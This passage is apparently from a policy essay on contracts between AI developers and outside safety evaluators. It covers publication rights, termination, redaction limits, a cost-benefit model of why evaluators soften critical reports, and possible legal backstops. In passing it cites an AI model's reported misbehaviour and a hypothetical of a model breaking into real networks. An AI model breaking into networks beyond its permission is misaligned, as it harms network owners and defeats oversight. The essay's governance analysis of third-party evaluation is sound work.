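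The developer should keep the tested version available for several months after publication. Charnock and colleagues point out that lasting access to the same version lets others repeat an evaluation and prevents developers from reporting only their best runs.

Brundage and colleagues also want findings to come with explicit conditions and to lapse when those conditions no longer hold. An evaluator should accept this, but the rule has to apply to the developer's evidence too. A model change that invalidates the evaluator's result of 14 out of 20 probably also invalidates the developer's five out of 20, in which case the developer needs new evidence for its determination.

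### Ending the engagement

If the developer cancels the contract after reading the draft, the evaluator may lose its publication rights unless the contract says otherwise. The evaluator's rights to work already done should therefore survive termination, regardless of who ends the contract or why. The evaluator should also be able to keep the records it needs to finish its report, under agreed security measures.

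It would also help if both sides announced the assessment when it began and either could later disclose that it had ended, when, and who ended it. From that disclosure alone, the public would learn only that something may have gone wrong. The public could also read the evaluator's findings if its right to publish them survived termination.

A developer that faced these terms might tell the evaluator less. This is a serious drawback because voluntary disclosures can be very informative. METR learned about some of GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour only because OpenAI chose to describe it.

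The contract could therefore distinguish evidence the developer must provide from anything it volunteers. Volunteered material would stay confidential unless the developer agreed to release it, but the evaluator could use it and tell readers whether its conclusion depended on confidential evidence. If an engineer volunteered that the model had once broken into a real network, the evaluator could raise its confidence in its conclusion from 80% to 95% and explain that confidential evidence had contributed. Some developers would still withhold information to avoid this. No published comparison measures how much information evaluators would lose by demanding strong publication rights, so they should probably introduce these rights first for threshold determinations and leave exploratory research on looser terms.

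### Why a right to publish may go unused

With all these clauses, the developer can no longer stop the report, but it can decline to work with the evaluator again. An evaluator that expects this may keep quiet despite its right to publish. It will speak if

B > qV

where B is the value it places on publishing, V is the value of future access to the developer's models and information, and q is the added chance of losing that access because it publishes.

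The evaluator can compare B and V by estimating how much of its own research budget it would give up for each. Suppose it would give up $1.5 million to publish this finding (B) and $5 million to keep its access for the next two years (V). It thinks it has a 15% chance of losing access if it drops the finding and a 55% chance if it publishes. The added chance, q, is 40 percentage points, so qV is 0.40 × $5 million = $2 million. This is more than B, so the evaluator stays silent.

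V includes the good an evaluator could do with future access, such as catching a more dangerous model next year. The pressure to soften one report is therefore hard to resist, even for an evaluator that is neither greedy nor cowardly, because it can sincerely believe that doing so will make the world safer.

Contract terms change the result in different ways:

| Terms | B | q | V | qV | Does the evaluator publish? |
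|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right to publish only | $1.5m | 40% | $5m | $2.0m | No |
| Developer also commits $1m of credits in advance | $1.5m | 40% | $4m | $1.6m | No |
| Developer guarantees the first of the two years of access | $1.5m | 40% | $2.5m | $1.0m | Yes |
| Developer can end access only for a cause the neutral party accepts | $1.5m | 10% | $5m | $0.5m | Yes |
| One year guaranteed, but the report appears after release | $0.9m | 40% | $2.5m | $1.0m | No |
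| One year guaranteed, but the developer can redact the reasons | $0.6m | 40% | $2.5m | $1.0m | No |

In the second row, committing the credits in advance reduces V because the evaluator keeps them whatever it publishes, and the same is true of fees. An evaluator that takes no fee starts with a lower V. With these numbers, though, protecting the money isn't enough, because most of V is the value of access. A guaranteed year of access removes half of what the evaluator could lose, if both years are equally valuable. A neutral check on termination reduces q, but not to zero, because the developer can still let the contract expire.

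The last two rows show why access guarantees can't replace the other clauses. Deadlines and limits on redaction keep B high, because a report is worth less to the evaluator if it comes too late to affect the release or if readers have no reason to believe it. A ban on silent exits mainly reduces q, because a developer that dropped a critical evaluator would have to do so publicly. Permission to inform regulators could reduce B, since an evaluator that has already warned the authorities may see less need to tell the public.

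Evaluators can also reduce V by having other work available. If METR lost its partnership with a company, for example, it could still test that company's released models, but not its unreleased ones.

An evaluator can also publish a softer report. Suppose that saying "the determination may be premature" would be worth $1 million to it and add only ten percentage points to the chance of losing access. The net value of the soft report is $1 million − (0.10 × $5 million) = $0.5 million. Silence is worth zero, and the blunt report is worth $1.5 million − $2 million = −$0.5 million. The evaluator therefore chooses the soft report, and nobody outside sees that it had a stronger opinion. With a neutral check on termination, the blunt report is worth $1 million. Even if the soft report then carried no risk to access, it would be worth $1 million minus the embarrassment of understating the evaluator's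 opinion, so the evaluator would choose the blunt one.

Something like q has affected real reports, as Wijk and colleagues admitted about the Hugging Face investigation. But after METR published a critical review of Anthropic's evidence on automated research in May 2026, Anthropic still let METR test Claude Opus 5.5 before its September release and review two sections of the company's next risk report. This suggests that q was fairly low at Anthropic, but it is weak evidence about other developers, especially any that have never invited a critical review.

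Other developers will also notice what an evaluator publishes. Suppose the evaluator works with four more companies, values its access to each at $5 million, and thinks a blunt report would add six percentage points to the chance of losing each one. This adds 4 × 0.06 × $5 million = $1.2 million to the cost of publishing it. Even if the first developer's contract reduces qV for that developer to $0.5 million, the total is $1.7 million, which exceeds B. One developer can't solve this problem, because its contract doesn't bind the others.

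### Necessary and helpful clauses

A clause is necessary if, without it, a developer could lawfully prevent the evaluator from giving a timely, reasoned dissent about the model the developer releases, or make it impossible to tell whether the dissent applied to that model. Other clauses make the evaluator more likely to use its rights or readers more likely to believe the evaluator.

| Clause | Necessary or helpful? | Has it appeared in a real engagement? |
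|---|---|---|
| Evaluator may publish its conclusion and confidence without approval | Necessary | Yes, for METR's conclusions in its four-company report and its study of AI research at Anthropic |
| Developer may not redact a named core of evidence | Necessary | Only in part: OpenAI agreed to let investigators describe the high-level scope and terms of the Hugging Face inquiry |
| Fixed time for comments, ending by release | Necessary | Only in part: the four companies got a draft a week before METR's planned publication date, with no power to block it |
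| Contract identifies the tested version | Necessary | Partly: METR knew it had the final checkpoint of GPT-5.6 Sol, but the contract wording is not public |
| Publication rights survive termination | Necessary | None disclosed |
| Redaction elsewhere only for listed reasons | Helpful | None disclosed |
| Report describes every removal | Helpful | Partly, in the Hugging Face report |
| Neutral party settles disputes | Helpful | None disclosed |
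| Notice of later changes, with a chance to retest | Helpful | None disclosed |
| No silent exit | Helpful | Partly: Anthropic announced METR's embedded work at the start |
| Fees don't depend on results | Helpful | Yes, in OpenAI's and Apollo's stated policies |
| Credits committed in advance | Helpful | None disclosed |
| Permission to inform regulators | Helpful | None disclosed |
| Access continues after a disagreement | Helpful | Not as a disclosed right, though METR kept its access to Anthropic in practice |

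The neutral party is helpful rather than essential because a court could settle the same disputes, though rarely before release. Continued access is also only helpful because an evaluator can publish without it, although the evaluator in the invented case would not.

### Will developers agree?

Any developer can refuse these terms and look for a less demanding evaluator. Brundage and colleagues therefore recommend standard terms of engagement, which would make it harder to shop around. Standard terms would also have some appeal for developers because they leave less to negotiate, as Charnock and colleagues note. A developer that accepted them could also tell customers that its evaluator had been free to disagree. Brundage and colleagues also propose that government buyers require audits on such terms from their AI suppliers.

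An evaluator with little bargaining power should probably ask for the five necessary clauses first and concede the rest. If the developer refuses any of the five, the work may still be worth doing, because a private warning can lead the developer to fix a problem. But the evaluator should then insist on the right to disclose the terms, and should not let the developer present the work as an independent check on its determination. METR took roughly this approach with GPT-5.6 Sol when it told readers that OpenAI could have blocked some of its conclusions.

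### What only law could supply

A contract binds only the parties that sign it, but a law could require every frontier developer to admit an evaluator on minimum terms. Developers could then no longer threaten to refuse all evaluators. If someone other than the developer also chose the evaluator, the evaluator would lose much less future work, from that developer and others, by writing a blunt report.

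Law could also protect the evaluator from parties outside the contract. A cloud provider or business partner might sue over information in the report even if the developer had agreed to publication. Brundage and colleagues propose safe harbours, which are legal protections for good-faith auditing and safety research, on the condition that auditors follow established best practices. Without that condition, the safe harbours would also protect careless evaluators.

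The paper also proposes an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the body that oversees the auditors of American public companies. This body could withdraw an evaluator's accreditation for poor work. A developer that thought an evaluator had been reckless could complain to it instead of cutting off access, and an evaluator that was too lenient could also lose its accreditation.

The hypothetical evaluator also lacks investigative powers. It sees only the documents listed in its contract and whatever the developer volunteers. If the developer hides a test in which the model broke into 16 networks, the evaluator may never find out. A regulator with legal powers could demand the records and penalise false answers.

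None of these clauses affects what the developer does next. In the invented case, it could publish a reply, keep its determination and release the model on schedule with the safeguards for a model below High. A law could require it to apply the High safeguards while a regulator examined the dispute, perhaps for no more than 30 days. A false alarm would then do more harm to the developer, which would give developers a stronger reason to influence their evaluators. Such a law would therefore make sense only if someone other than the developer chose the evaluator and the evaluator's access did not depend on the developer's goodwill.
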